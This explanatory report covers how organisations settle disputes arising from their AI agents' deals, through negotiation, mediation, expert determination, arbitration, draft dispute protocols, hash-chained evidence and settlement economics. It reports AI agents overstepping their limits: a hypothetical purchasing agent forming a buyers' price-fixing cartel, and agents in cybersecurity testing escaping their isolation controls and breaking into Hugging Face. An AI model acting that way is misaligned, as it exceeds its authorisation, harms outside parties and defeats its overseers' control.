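# Settling disputes between organisations that run AI agents: negotiation, mediation, arbitration and the use of AI neutrals

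## What a dispute between AI agents is, and the steps for settling one

In commerce, an AI agent is software that acts on someone's behalf, such as by ordering stock, delivering work, or approving or paying an invoice. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. When a deal between two organisations' agents goes wrong, the principals have a dispute over who bears the loss. They may settle it themselves. If they cannot, they may turn to a neutral, a third party (a person or, in some newer schemes, an AI system) that either helps them agree or decides for them.

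Businesses settled disputes in these ways long before software could place an order, but agents leave a weaker record. A human buyer can usually explain what she ordered and why. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* introduces a paper by the association's president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman, who worry about deals in which nobody can explain what an agent agreed to, or on whose authority. They expect courts to fall back on doctrines not designed for autonomous agents, with costly and unpredictable results. The association earns money by administering private arbitrations, so its prediction about the courts should be treated with some caution.

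### How the disputes arise

Late delivery is the simplest case. If the contract states the deadline in a form that a program can read, the program can compare it with the delivery timestamp to determine whether the seller missed it. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft protocol for agent disputes from the company SwarmSync.AI, classifies claims by a similar test. Code can decide some claims from signed records, such as a claim that the agent went outside a limit its principal had written as an exact rule, or that it acted after its authorisation had expired. Other claims need judgement because the work fails the agreed checks, the checks are missing or contradictory, or the work passes every check but is still no use to the buyer.

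Stone makes this split because a tamper-evident log proves which actions an agent took, but not whether they were what the principal had asked for. Stone reads data from Kleros, an online service whose crowdsourced jurors decide disputes, as showing that about 40% of cases in decentralised arbitration are mainly about an ambiguous specification rather than whether anyone did the work. The share among agents could be lower if they write exact specifications, or higher if they accept vague ones at high speed.

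When an agent exceeds its authority, the loss may fall on a principal that never wanted the deal. A purchasing agent with a $1,000 limit has overstepped if it places an order for $4,000, but it is harder to tell whether an agent has overstepped an instruction in ordinary language. In a hypothetical from PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026), a company tells its agent to find the lowest price, and the agent agrees with other buyers' agents that none of them will pay suppliers more than a set amount. The company never asked for a buyers' cartel, but the agent arguably followed its instruction. The company could then face antitrust scrutiny and a separate dispute with its AI supplier over which of them should have prevented the agreement. Mondaq's *AI agents are starting to act inside the transaction* gives what is probably a better forecast of the first wave of cases,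 in which companies dispute mistaken purchases, unexpected renewals and wrong products, and each company in the chain tries to shift the loss to another.

The other side of such a deal needs to know whether the order binds the company behind the agent. Mondaq's *Contracting by agent when the agent clicks who assents* proposes testing whether the principal's earlier delegation, taken together with the agent's later conduct, amounts to assent to the terms. The principal's later actions can matter too. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* explains that a court might find that a customer ratified an unauthorised act, which means approving it after the fact. For example, a firm that finds 400 unwanted chairs in its warehouse and starts using them has weakened its case that the order does not bind it.

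Agents can cause losses even when none of them breaks an agreement. *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) describes clashes between agents that change a shared resource. In the simplest type, the result depends on which agent acts first, as when two firms' agents both edit a shared delivery schedule. The paper's worked example is harder to foresee. A mobile network operator raises the capacity of one "slice", a portion of the network set aside for one service. The radio software takes capacity from a neighbouring slice within a fraction of a second, but the software that reroutes traffic needs seconds to minutes to catch up. Meanwhile, the admission software is already letting in users under the new, larger quota, and the neighbouring slice temporarily misses its performance target. Each program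 did its job correctly, and checking their instructions one by one would have revealed no error. If the programs belonged to different companies, a neutral might find no party at fault. Rules fixed in advance, such as an order of priority or a cap on what each agent may take, are more useful here than a judgement afterwards.

Whatever the cause, the parties are the principals. Stone's draft lets an agent raise a flag when it detects a problem, but only a principal, or a delegate it has named, can file a claim. The closest decided cases point the same way, though neither involved two AI agents dealing with each other. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce can the law of contract adapt* recounts how Air Canada tried to escape liability by calling its website chatbot a separate legal entity, but the tribunal treated it as a tool, part of the airline's website. In the other case, the cryptocurrency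 exchange Quoine argued that its customer's trading software was more than a tool, so that the software's knowledge would count as the customer's.

### A dataset for $5,000

Suppose a seller's agent delivers a labelled dataset, a collection of examples each tagged with its correct answer, for the buyer to train an AI model on. The $5,000 price is in escrow, meaning a third party holds the money until the parties meet the agreed conditions or someone decides their dispute. The contract requires 95% accuracy but contains no method for measuring it. The buyer measures 91% and the seller measures 96%, and the buyer wants all its money back.

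Neither side is necessarily lying. Suppose each had checked 100 labels picked at random, and 93.5% of all the labels were correct. The two results would differ by five or more points about one time in five by chance alone. If each side had checked 2,000 labels, chance would be very unlikely to produce a gap that large, and the cause would have to be a difference in method. The two sides might be using different reference answers, or scoring items with two defensible labels differently.

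The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* sets out four questions for such disputes: who is ultimately behind an action, on whose behalf they act, what the parties agreed and on what terms, and what authority the agent had. In the dataset sale, the parties dispute only the third question, about the terms. The buyer would probably say the data is of poor quality, but that depends on what "95% accuracy" means, which the contract leaves open. Even if the parties agreed on the accuracy figure, they would still have to settle the refund. If the true accuracy is 91%, the buyer has a dataset that is mostly right and can be corrected, and it is far from obvious that the buyer should also get back the full $5,000.

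### Four methods

Four methods are available to the two companies. They differ in who controls the outcome and in whether the result binds.

| Method | Who controls the outcome | Does it bind? | In the dataset sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The parties | Only once they agree on a settlement | The seller offers to correct labels or to cut the price |
| Mediation | The parties, with a neutral's help | Only once they agree on a settlement | A mediator looks for terms that both would accept |
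| Expert determination | An expert, on a technical question and under a formula the parties fixed in advance | Usually, because the parties' contract makes it binding | The expert measures the accuracy and applies the formula to the price |
| Arbitration | An arbitrator chosen under the parties' agreement | Yes | The arbitrator rules on what "95% accuracy" means and who gets the money |

A mediator can make suggestions, ask questions and carry offers between the parties, but either party can walk away. An arbitrator makes a decision, called an award, that binds both parties even if the loser disagrees with it.

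In expert determination, an expert decides only the question that the parties put. The method works best when the answer can be measured, such as how many minutes a service was down or how many labels are wrong. The dataset contract has neither a measuring method nor a formula that turns a shortfall into a sum of money. The companies could still use an expert if they first agreed on a method, such as having two independent annotators check 500 random labels. If they told the expert to pick a method, the expert would be interpreting the contract, and the loser could complain that this was a job for an arbitrator. Stone's draft does not include expert determination, and its nearest equivalent is the class of claims that code settles from the records.

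### The order of the steps, and when to skip one

Parties usually try the methods in the order of the table because each costs more than the one before and gives them less control over the decision. Negotiation takes only the time of people or agents the companies already have. Mediation adds a neutral's fee, and expert determination adds a fee and the cost of the tests. In arbitration the parties must also prepare evidence and arguments for someone who starts out knowing nothing about the deal. Stone's draft would set the filing fee at 10% of the transaction's value, refunded if the filer wins, so the buyer of the dataset would pay $500 before anyone had examined the labels. The alternative to all four is a court, and US civil disputes take 344 days on average, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026). The figure appears in coverage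 of a product marketed for its speed, but even a third of that time would be long for a $5,000 sale.

Besides affecting cost, negotiation gives the two sides more control over the outcome. An arbitrator applies the contract, which may allow only a few results, such as releasing the money or returning it. In a negotiation, the seller can offer to relabel the worst tenth of the data by Friday, or to cut the price of the next order by a third. Such terms may be worth more to both sides than anything an arbitrator could award, but they are lost once somebody else decides the dispute.

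A party that gains from delay can use each step of the ladder to stall for another few weeks, and the seller goes unpaid while the money sits in escrow. So a company should skip any step that has no real chance of helping.

The clearest reason to skip mediation is urgency. If the other side's agent is still placing orders or overwriting a shared file, the first step is to stop it, by cutting off its access or asking a court for an emergency order, and to talk afterwards. Where records answer the whole question, a mediator adds nothing, and Stone's draft even bars such claims from arbitration. Mediation is also a poor choice when the other side does not reply, or when a human mediator's fee would use up much of the sum in dispute, as could easily happen with $5,000. If the same unclear clause appears in hundreds of running contracts, a company may prefer to go straight to an arbitrator, since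 a compromise on one sale would leave the other contracts as unclear as before. But an award binds only the parties to it, so this helps mainly when the same two companies trade repeatedly.

A few matters cannot be settled through these steps. Two companies can divide the losses from a price-fixing agreement between their agents, but they cannot settle the case that a competition authority might bring. The Mondaq article on loss events makes a similar point about a ruling involving the AI company Perplexity, saying that an agent's creator, and possibly its user, could face criminal liability under hacking statutes if the agent keeps using a shop's site after the merchant has expressly revoked its access.

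Some systems for agents leave out mediation by design. A setup guide that Heurist hosts describes one such scheme, which runs on a test network with mock money. Each party proposes an outcome, and if the proposals match, the dispute ends. If they differ, either party can send the case to an AI jury, which considers whether the evidence supports one statement, and the winner claims the funds. This is quick and cheap, but it would be too crude for the dataset dispute, because nobody in the process has the job of suggesting a compromise between 91% and 96%.

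### An old idea with little practice

Researchers on multi-agent systems, programs in which several software agents must cooperate or compete, had these methods decades before language models. *Intelligent Techniques for Resolving Conflicts of Knowledge in Multi-Agent Decision Support Systems*, a survey by Khalil, Abdel-Aziz and colleagues (2014), treats negotiation, mediation and arbitration as the three basic strategies for resolving conflicts between agents. Like lawyers, it distinguishes arbitration from mediation by the requirement that the agents accept the arbitrator's decision. The survey builds on work going back to the 1980s. Sycara applied utility theory to conflict resolution in 1988, and Adler and colleagues tested eight strategies on network management problems in 1989. In 1994, Rosenschein and Zlotkin published a theory of negotiation between machines in which each agent rationally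 maximises its own expected payoff.

*Dispute Resolution Using Argumentation-Based Mediation* (Trescak, Sierra and colleagues, 2014) describes early programs that mediate, including MEDIATOR, which chose a plan by reasoning from earlier cases, and PERSUADER, which tackled labour disputes by restructuring the parties' goals. The paper's own mediator works in rounds. Each of the two agents gives the mediator some knowledge or resources, the mediator tries to build a solution from everything it now has, and the agents accept or reject it. If only one agent rejects the solution, the two negotiate over it. If both reject it, the mediator records the failure and starts another round. It gives up when it has no solution and neither agent has anything new to add.

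In one example, an agent wants to hang a picture and has a hammer and a screw but no nail. Another wants to hang a mirror and has a nail but no hammer. The mediator has a screwdriver and a rule in its knowledge base that a mirror can hang from a screw. The second agent can therefore hang the mirror with the first agent's screw and the mediator's screwdriver, and give the first agent its nail for the picture.

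The definitions apply to commerce better than the assumptions do. Trescak and colleagues' agents believe whatever the mediator tells them and give away anything they do not need when another agent asks for it. No company would use such an agent to deal with a supplier. Khalil and colleagues write that an arbitrator usually has more complete knowledge than the agents in dispute, but an arbitrator in the dataset case would start out knowing less than either side. Their three strategies also leave out expert determination, which comes from commercial contracts.

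As of November 2026 there is no public report of a dispute between two organisations' AI agents that has gone through a formal mediation, expert determination or arbitration. The closest example is at the first step, negotiation. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Startup Causa Prima raises $20 million to tackle billing disputes*, describes a platform where buyers' and suppliers' agents negotiate billing disputes and payment terms. Formal online processes do exist for people. Kleros jurors decide some customers' claims at Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, and Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the American Arbitration Association already has an AI arbitrator in service. The systems meant for agents have mostly only been announced or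 trialled. A consortium launched a standard called Internet Court in July 2026, but in September Unchained's *How GenLayer is building a court system for disputes between AI agents* described GenLayer, the network that would supply its AI judges, as not yet live. The payments company Circle has outlined a mix of AI and human arbitrators, which its chief executive did not describe as live either, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026). Abba Baba, by its own account, has software that passes unclear cases from fixed rules to an AI model and then to a human administrator, so far on a test network. Trade between agents is itself new. In June 2026 the companies ClawBank and Shodai claimed that two of ClawBank's own agents, trading a logo, had signed the first contract of its kind, in a form both people and programs can read, according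 to Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian*. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026) repeats a forecast by the research firm Gartner that agents will handle more than $15 trillion of purchases between businesses by 2028.

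## Agreeing the procedure and keeping the evidence beforehand

Before the sale, the buyer and seller of the $5,000 dataset could have agreed in a few minutes on how to measure accuracy. Now that one has measured 91% and the other 96%, each has a reason to insist on the method that favours it. The same problem arises with the choice of neutral, the deadlines and the rest of the procedure, so companies do best to agree on all of these before either knows which side of a dispute it will be on.

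### What to settle before the first order

The contract should name a forum, the person or body that will handle a dispute, such as an arbitration institution, a named expert or a particular court. It should also name the governing law, since countries may differ on when an agent's acceptance binds the company behind it. Without these two choices, the companies may spend months arguing about where the dispute should be heard.

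Value thresholds keep the cost of a dispute in proportion to the money at stake. For example, a program might decide claims under $1,000 and a person might decide the rest. Agents complicate this because they repeat their mistakes. If an agent places 1,000 faulty orders of $50 each, every claim falls under the threshold, but the total loss is $50,000. The contract should therefore state whether the threshold applies to each order or to all claims with the same cause.

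The companies also need deadlines for complaining about a delivery, answering a claim, sending evidence and deciding the case. The deadline for complaining must leave the buyer enough time to inspect what it bought, and both sides should keep their logs until every deadline has passed. They should also decide whether an agent may start a claim itself or a named person must do it.

The procedure needs rules for what happens when someone doesn't respond. A buyer that says nothing after delivery is probably satisfied, so it is reasonable to pay the seller. A company that ignores a claim may be stalling, or the claim may have gone to an agent whose messages nobody reads. If a neutral misses the deadline, that doesn't show who is right, so the money should stay where it is.

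The two companies in the dataset sale could cover all this in half a page. They might choose New York law, name an arbitrator, and give the buyer 14 days to complain and the seller seven days to answer. If the seller does not answer, the arbitrator decides using only the buyer's evidence. If the arbitrator does not decide within 30 days, the money stays in escrow and a named institution appoints a replacement.

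### Terms at a fixed place on the website

An agent has to find a company's terms before it can agree to them. The Legal Context Protocol, which the American Arbitration Association and the software company Integra Ledger launched in June 2026, has every company that adopts it put a small file in the same place on its website, so agents know where to look. A version of the protocol's document *The Standard* from before the launch requires only one entry in that file, a link to the company's terms. The terms must be a separate file that anyone can download, rather than part of a web page.

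Terms kept in a separate file are easy to hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. In the procedure that the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes, the buying agent downloads the terms before it commits and checks them against the fingerprint that came with the quote. The payment record then includes the fingerprint, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If they later disagree about which version applied, either side can recompute the fingerprint from its copy and compare it with the one in the payment record. In the dataset sale, this would prove that the contract said "95% accuracy", but neither side disputes that wording.

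The dispute section of the file is optional. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* lists entries for the method, the jurisdiction, a filing contact, and a hash of the dispute clause, which lets an agent check that the clause matches a published one word for word. In the American Arbitration Association's May 2026 podcast *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, McCormack said that some sellers will not want a dispute clause and that the protocol does not require one. She added that the protocol does not address agents that hallucinate or exceed their authority.

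Her own example shows that a reliable record can hurt the company that keeps it. A manufacturer misconfigures its purchasing agent, so it accepts suppliers' terms that make the manufacturer pay if anyone sues the supplier. Over a weekend the agent completes 12,000 transactions. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices, and by the time anyone notices the mistake, the company has ratified most of the deals. With the protocol in place, the suppliers could prove the terms at once. A buyer could protect itself by letting its agent accept only terms whose fingerprints its lawyers have already approved.

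McCormack argues that the association is a credible convener because it has no commercial stake in the volume of transactions, but it does have a stake in which provider handles the disputes. Legal Context Protocol describes an implementation by Integra that connects the dispute entry to the association's own arbitration service. Sellers can name another provider, but many will probably use the one already connected.

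### Evidence that both sides can check

*Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), a draft from a company called Consulate, starts once something has gone wrong. It defines standard messages between the parties' agents and a dispute service. The claimant's agent files a claim that identifies its organisation, the amount, the contract and the method the parties agreed on. The other side replies with what it admits and denies, its defences and any counterclaim. Both then send evidence, each item with a hash, a signature and a timestamp from an independent source. A panel of people, AI systems or both issues a signed decision in two formats, one for programs and one for people.

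The service records each of these steps in a log that anyone can check for tampering. Every entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If a buyer claims $5,000, the seller files its test report, and someone later changes the claim to $3,000, the claim's hash will no longer match the one stored with the test report. To hide the edit, they would have to rebuild every later entry, and each entry needs a new signature. To check the log, a program verifies the signatures, recomputes the hashes, compares each with the copy in the next entry and confirms that the timestamps are in order.

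If the dataset companies used this system, the arbitrator would still receive two authentic, unaltered test reports with conflicting results. A signature proves who submitted a report and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its measurements are correct.

The log also begins only when somebody files a claim. If the seller rewrote its delivery records the day before, the log would preserve the rewritten version. Two companies can close most of this gap by sending each other a fingerprint (hash) of the day's records every evening, before any dispute arises. The fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the records, but it lets each side detect whether the other has altered them later. In ADRP, the draft protocol by Stone, the first entry in the dispute log contains the hash of the last entry in the delivery log, which links the two logs more directly.

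### A mandate signed in advance

Stone also builds on payment records. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records called mandates for the principal's instruction, the particular order and the payment. These are useful evidence in disputes over authority. For example, a signed spending limit helps a party show that an agent exceeded it without relying on anyone's memory. But AP2 does not handle the disputes themselves. A comparison by Legal Context Protocol, which has an interest in promoting its own solution, lists merchants' terms and dispute resolution among what AP2 defers.

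To fill that gap, Stone adds an arbitration mandate, which a principal signs when it first deploys its agent. The mandate sets out a pool of arbitrators, the governing law, a fee schedule, the value thresholds, the size of an appeal panel, the language and what happens if the arbitrators miss their deadline. The agent's credentials contain the mandate's hash, and an agent without a mandate cannot take part in any transaction that allows for a dispute. A principal may replace its mandate at any time, but the old one still applies to deals already under way, so nobody can change the rules after a delivery goes wrong.

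However, each principal signs its own mandate, and two mandates might name different laws. The draft has no rule for choosing between them. It provides only that challenges to the mandate framework itself go to some other legal forum. The Legal Context Protocol has a similar problem if a buyer and a seller each publish terms. Two companies that trade regularly would be safer signing one document together.

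A mandate is also weaker evidence of what the principal intended if the agent wrote it. Stone concedes that a confused or compromised system could generate an order the principal never intended, and that the draft does not solve this for ordinary transactions. The signature would be valid, and the parties would still be disputing whether the principal should be held responsible for the order.

The draft is inconsistent about what should happen when arbitrators don't respond. Its text recommends keeping the money in escrow and appointing a new panel, so that nobody can win a case by knocking the arbitrators offline. But its table of settings lists a refund to the buyer as the default when arbitrators miss their deadline. Under that default, a buyer with a weak claim would gain from the attack that Stone wants to make pointless.

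### Who may start a dispute

Under ADRP, agents may flag a problem, but only principals or their delegates may file. A flag is a short signed message from the agent to its own principal. The mandate must name the delegate, which might be a compliance team. Stone's reason for the rule is that American law treats an agent of this kind as the means by which a principal acts.

In Kotecha's draft, however, the agent itself files the claim, on behalf of an organisation named in the message. Agent Legal Context's *Dispute Resolution*, an earlier draft of what became the Legal Context Protocol, also let agents file within the limits of their authority. It let sellers resolve small disputes automatically if they disclosed the threshold, and it required a route to a human process for the rest.

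Letting agents file small claims makes sense, since no company will pay someone to study a $12 refund. A faulty agent could, however, file 10,000 claims overnight, or reply to a claim by admitting something its principal would have denied. Capping the number of claims an agent can file each day, and leaving admissions and settlements to people, would avoid the worst of this.

Relying on a human to file disputes also has a drawback, because the buyer can miss the deadline. For mid-sized transactions, ADRP gives the buyer 72 hours to dispute a delivery, and an agent's flag also lapses after 72 hours. If an agent raises a flag at six on Friday evening before a three-day weekend, the deadline passes on Monday evening while the office is still closed, and the buyer loses its claim even though its agent spotted the fault immediately.

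| To agree in advance | Legal Context Protocol | Kotecha's draft | Stone's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Optional entry in the seller's file | Named in the parties' dispute agreement | Arbitrators from a pool that SwarmSync.AI curates |
| Governing law | Optional entry | Left to the parties | Compulsory field in the mandate |
| Value thresholds | None | Each service can publish the largest claim it takes | Human arbitrators above $1,000 |
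| Deadlines | None | Left to the service's rules | 72 hours or 14 days to dispute a delivery, depending on the transaction |
| Who files | Not specified | An agent, for its organisation | A principal or its delegate |
| Silence | Not specified | The service may decide against a party that does not reply | A silent buyer's money goes to the seller; a missed ruling triggers the default action |

### The line missing from the dataset contract

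A complete record of an agent's actions may not settle a dispute. In Stone's invented example, a small business sends its agent to book a $250 hotel room in "Portland". The agent books one in Portland, Maine, but the business wanted Portland, Oregon. Nobody disputes the log of what the agent did. The order contained no checks, so the case goes to a panel of AI arbitrators, who return $175 to the business and give the hotel $75. This seems hard on the hotel, which supplied the room the agent ordered. A check that the address was in Oregon would have stopped the booking.

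ADRP therefore requires every order to contain acceptance criteria, the checks that decide whether the delivered work is good enough. Stone added these criteria to AP2's order mandate. A check can look for a pattern in the text, test whether the data has the right structure, or run a function whose code the parties fixed by its hash. The parties can also mark an item for human review, which sends any dispute about it to arbitration.

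Suppose the dataset has 50,000 rows at ten cents each. The obvious checks would be that there are 50,000 rows, that none is a duplicate and that every label comes from the agreed list. The seller's file passes these checks, but none of them tests accuracy, so the buyer would have to claim that the criteria were incomplete or that the data was unfit for its purpose. Either claim needs an arbitrator, and the draft would send it to human arbitrators because the sale is worth more than $1,000.

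One added clause would have prevented this: "Accuracy is the share of labels that match a reference set of 2,000 rows drawn at random. An independent annotator labels the set from the attached guide and seals it before work starts. A pass is 1,900 matches or more." The guide settles which label to use when two are defensible. The annotator seals the set by giving both sides its hash, so the buyer cannot change the answers after seeing the delivery. The seller does not know which rows will be tested, so it cannot take extra care over them. Once the annotator opens the set, either party's program can count the matches. Having two people label each reference row, at the same ten cents per label, would cost $400, or 8% of the price.

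A larger reference set makes a substandard dataset less likely to pass by luck. A dataset that is 93.5% accurate would pass a 95% test on 500 rows about one time in ten, but on 2,000 rows it would pass less than one time in 200. A dataset that is exactly 95% accurate fails nearly half the time whatever the sample size, so a seller should aim well above the pass mark or negotiate a lower one.

A further line could settle the refund, for example by cutting the price by 5% for each point below 95%, and proportionally for part of a point. At 93.5% the buyer would get back $375. Small errors would then matter less, because a difference of a tenth of a point would move $25 rather than decide who gets $5,000. ADRP can't apply such a formula because its outcomes are release, refund or a split that the arbitrators choose. The formula would have to go in the ordinary contract, with an expert or a program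 to apply it. The draft also lists a failed acceptance check among the claims that arbitrators must decide, even when code can establish the failure. The dataset companies would do better to agree that the count is final.

Few buyers will write lines like these without help. Stone requires any system built on the draft to include a tool that turns ordinary English into checks, and expects transactions under $10 to be uneconomic without one.

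### How far to rely on these texts

None of the three is an adopted standard like the rules for email. Kotecha and Stone each posted an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Drafts lapse after six months and, under their standard notice, should be cited only as work in progress. Kotecha's lapsed on 17 April 2026. The second version of Stone's is dated September 2026 and lapses in March 2027. Both drafts come from companies that would sell services related to them.

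The Legal Context Protocol has much more support. The American Arbitration Association named Google, IBM, Circle and Wayfair among the protocol's founding contributors and plans to hand control of it to a neutral foundation. However, contributing to a protocol is a smaller commitment than using it for purchases. National Law Review's *AAA Launches AI Ambassador Program as Dispute Resolution Enters the Agentic Era* describes the association's next step, a group of 37 lawyers who will write guidance on topics including AI-based evidence and automated transactions. The protocol's scope has narrowed during development. The earlier *Dispute Resolution* draft had a full sequence of steps from filing to enforcement, while the version from just before the launch leaves those steps to whichever provider the seller names.

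Kotecha calls Consulate's service the first production deployment of the Agentic Dispute Protocol, but describes no cases. Parts of the draft also look unfinished. For example, it refers to a "Federal Dispute Act", which does not exist; Kotecha presumably means the Federal Arbitration Act. Stone is more open about what remains to be done, and requires a 90-day trial before general release. The trial would run alongside real transactions without deciding them, and is meant to test whether buyers will write usable checks and whether at least 60% of disputes can end without an arbitrator.

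The numbers in ADRP deserve particular caution. Stone credits the design to a session in April 2026 in which nine AI agents argued over it, though the acknowledgements name ten. ADRP cites only Kleros's home page for its claim that about 40% of Kleros cases depend on ambiguity, so the claim is unverified. Its claim that online marketplaces resolve 60% to 95% of disputes automatically is also unverified, because the reference list has only general descriptions of Upwork's and Stripe's dispute processes and nothing for eBay. Two of the AI agents estimated the chance that a typical order will contain adequate checks, one at 25% and the other at 35 to 45%. Those are guesses by software, but if they are anywhere near right, most disputed orders would go to an arbitrator, and the savings from automatic decisions would be small.

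### When there was no contract

These preparations depend on the two companies intending to deal with each other. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got past their isolation controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. No known agreement between the companies covered such an event. Published terms would hardly have helped, because an intruder that neither buys anything nor reads the terms has not agreed to them.

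When Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, it did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until it saw the disclosure. The evidence was therefore split between Hugging Face, which had the traces in its own systems, and OpenAI, which had the records of what its agents had been doing and why.

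Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the agents' full execution traces before any ruling on fault. He also wanted $100 million worth of computing power, and OpenAI had agreed to neither by late July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) described the first demand as a call for "radical transparency". According to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian account of a CNN interview, he stayed out of court because the company, with about 200 employees, had neither the resources nor the wish for long litigation against a large AI developer. The computing power was meant for building better defences against such attacks, and he described the talks as good.

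So the companies negotiated, without a neutral as far as is publicly known, over a remedy that a court would be unlikely to order. OpenAI published its own report in August, and an independent report by the evaluation organisation METR estimated that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. METR also cautioned that the logs had missed part of the agents' activity, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). A hash chain cannot recover activity that was never recorded. No settlement had become public by early November, and one may be less pressing now that Nvidia, which supplies OpenAI's chips, has agreed to buy Hugging Face.

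A public-interest law group did sue OpenAI in September (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group is asking a judge to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California's attorney general has since sued too, citing the intrusion as one of 80 incidents (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Hugging Face doesn't control either case, and settling privately with OpenAI would not end them.

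Two companies in this position can still sign an agreement after the event to mediate or arbitrate. The agreement should state the exact question, such as what the clean-up cost and how much of it the other company should pay, and name the neutral and the governing law. It should require both sides to preserve their logs and exchange them under a confidentiality rule, and suspend the legal time limit for suing while the process runs. Getting both sides to sign is harder than before the event, because each now knows how strong its case is. Privacy may be another obstacle, because arbitration usually takes place in private. That would suit a company accused of losing control of its agents, but Delangue wanted the records made public.

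If the other company refuses to sign an arbitration agreement, the injured company can only negotiate or go to court. Litigation is slow, but a judge can order the other side to hand over its logs. For a company that holds only half the evidence, that may matter more than a quick private ruling.

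## Negotiating a settlement directly

The buyer and seller of the $5,000 dataset can still end their dispute without paying anyone else if they agree on a refund. Whether any refund would suit both depends on what each expects if the talks fail. Economists modelled this for court cases in the early 1970s. *An Economic Analysis of the Courts* (Landes, 1971) started with criminal trials, and Richard Posner and John Gould published similar models in 1973. The same reasoning applies to arbitration.

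### When both sides prefer a settlement

Call the sum at stake V. The buyer puts its own chance of winning at p_b, and the seller puts the buyer's chance at p_s. Arbitrating would cost the buyer c_b and the seller c_s, whoever wins. The buyer therefore expects to come out of arbitration with p_b·V − c_b, and should accept any refund larger than that. The seller expects to lose p_s·V + c_s, and should pay any refund smaller than that. The range between the two figures is the settlement zone, and it exists only if

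(p_b − p_s)·V < c_b + c_s

The left side is the dollar value of the two companies' disagreement about the odds, and the right side is what they would save by not arbitrating.

Suppose arbitration would cost each company $600, though real fees may be much higher. If the buyer thinks it has a 60% chance of winning and the seller thinks the buyer's chance is 50%, the buyer should accept anything above $2,400 and the seller should pay anything up to $3,100. A refund of $2,750 would leave each of them $350 better off than it expects to be after arbitration. But if the buyer thinks its chance is 80%, it will want at least $3,400, and the seller will still pay no more than $3,100.

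| Buyer's estimate | Seller's estimate | Cost to each side | Least the buyer accepts | Most the seller pays | Settlement zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | $600 | $2,400 | $3,100 | $700 wide |
| 80% | 50% | $600 | $3,400 | $3,100 | None |
| 65% | 65% | $600 | $2,650 | $3,850 | $1,200 wide |
| 60% | 50% | $50 | $2,950 | $2,550 | None |

With estimates of 80% and 50%, more rounds of offers would waste time. The two estimates can't both be right, but neither company yet has a reason to think its own is wrong. The dispute should move to a mediator, who may persuade one side to revise its estimate, or to someone who can decide it.

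As the row with $50 costs shows, a ten-point disagreement is enough to close the zone when AI arbitration costs almost nothing, so more disputes will go to a decision. This is not necessarily bad, because the companies lose only $100 between them by failing to settle. But a provider that promises both cheaper rulings and more settlements is probably promising too much.

The rule on who pays the costs also changes the zone. Steven Shavell compared four such rules, including the American one, under which each side pays its own costs, and the British one, under which the loser pays for both. Suppose the buyer puts its chance of winning at 70% and the seller puts the buyer's chance at 50%. If each pays its own $600, the zone runs from $2,900 to $3,100. If the loser pays the whole $1,200, the buyer expects $3,500 minus a 30% chance of that bill, or $3,140, and the seller expects to lose $2,500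 plus a 50% chance of it, or $3,100. The zone disappears because the buyer expects to pay only 30% of the bill and the seller only 50%, so neither expects to pay the remaining 20%. The refundable filing fee in Stone's draft also tends to narrow the zone, since a confident buyer expects to get the fee back.

*The Effects of Fee Shifting on the Settlement Rate* sets out a weakness in the model. If both parties agree on the odds, the condition reduces to the costs being greater than zero, so every case should settle. Real cases do not all settle, and Posner and Shavell explained this by the parties' differing estimates. Later economists objected that a party should learn something from finding that the other side sees the odds differently. A buyer who puts the odds at 80% and discovers that the seller puts them at 50% ought to wonder what the seller knows. In *Litigation with Symmetric Bargaining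 and Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Friedman and Wittman (2003) gave each side its own private indication of the likely judgment. They found that a trial can happen even when the defendant's indication points to a higher judgment than the plaintiff's, although the simple formula implies that such a case would always settle.

### Why private limits can block a deal

The table shows both limits, but in a real negotiation each company knows only its own. The buyer would take $2,400 but claims it needs $3,200. The seller would pay $3,100 but claims it can't go above $2,300. If both hold out too long, they go to arbitration and spend $1,200 that they could have kept.

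In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can remove this problem completely. They considered a buyer and a seller of a single item who each know only their own valuation of it and can't be sure that a profitable price exists. No procedure can, at the same time, produce a trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does, make honesty each side's best strategy, leave neither side worse off for taking part, and run without outside money. *Non-Excludable Bilateral Trade Between Groups* (2023) calls this theorem one of the most famous impossibility results in economics. It applies in the same way to a dispute, with the refund in place of the price.

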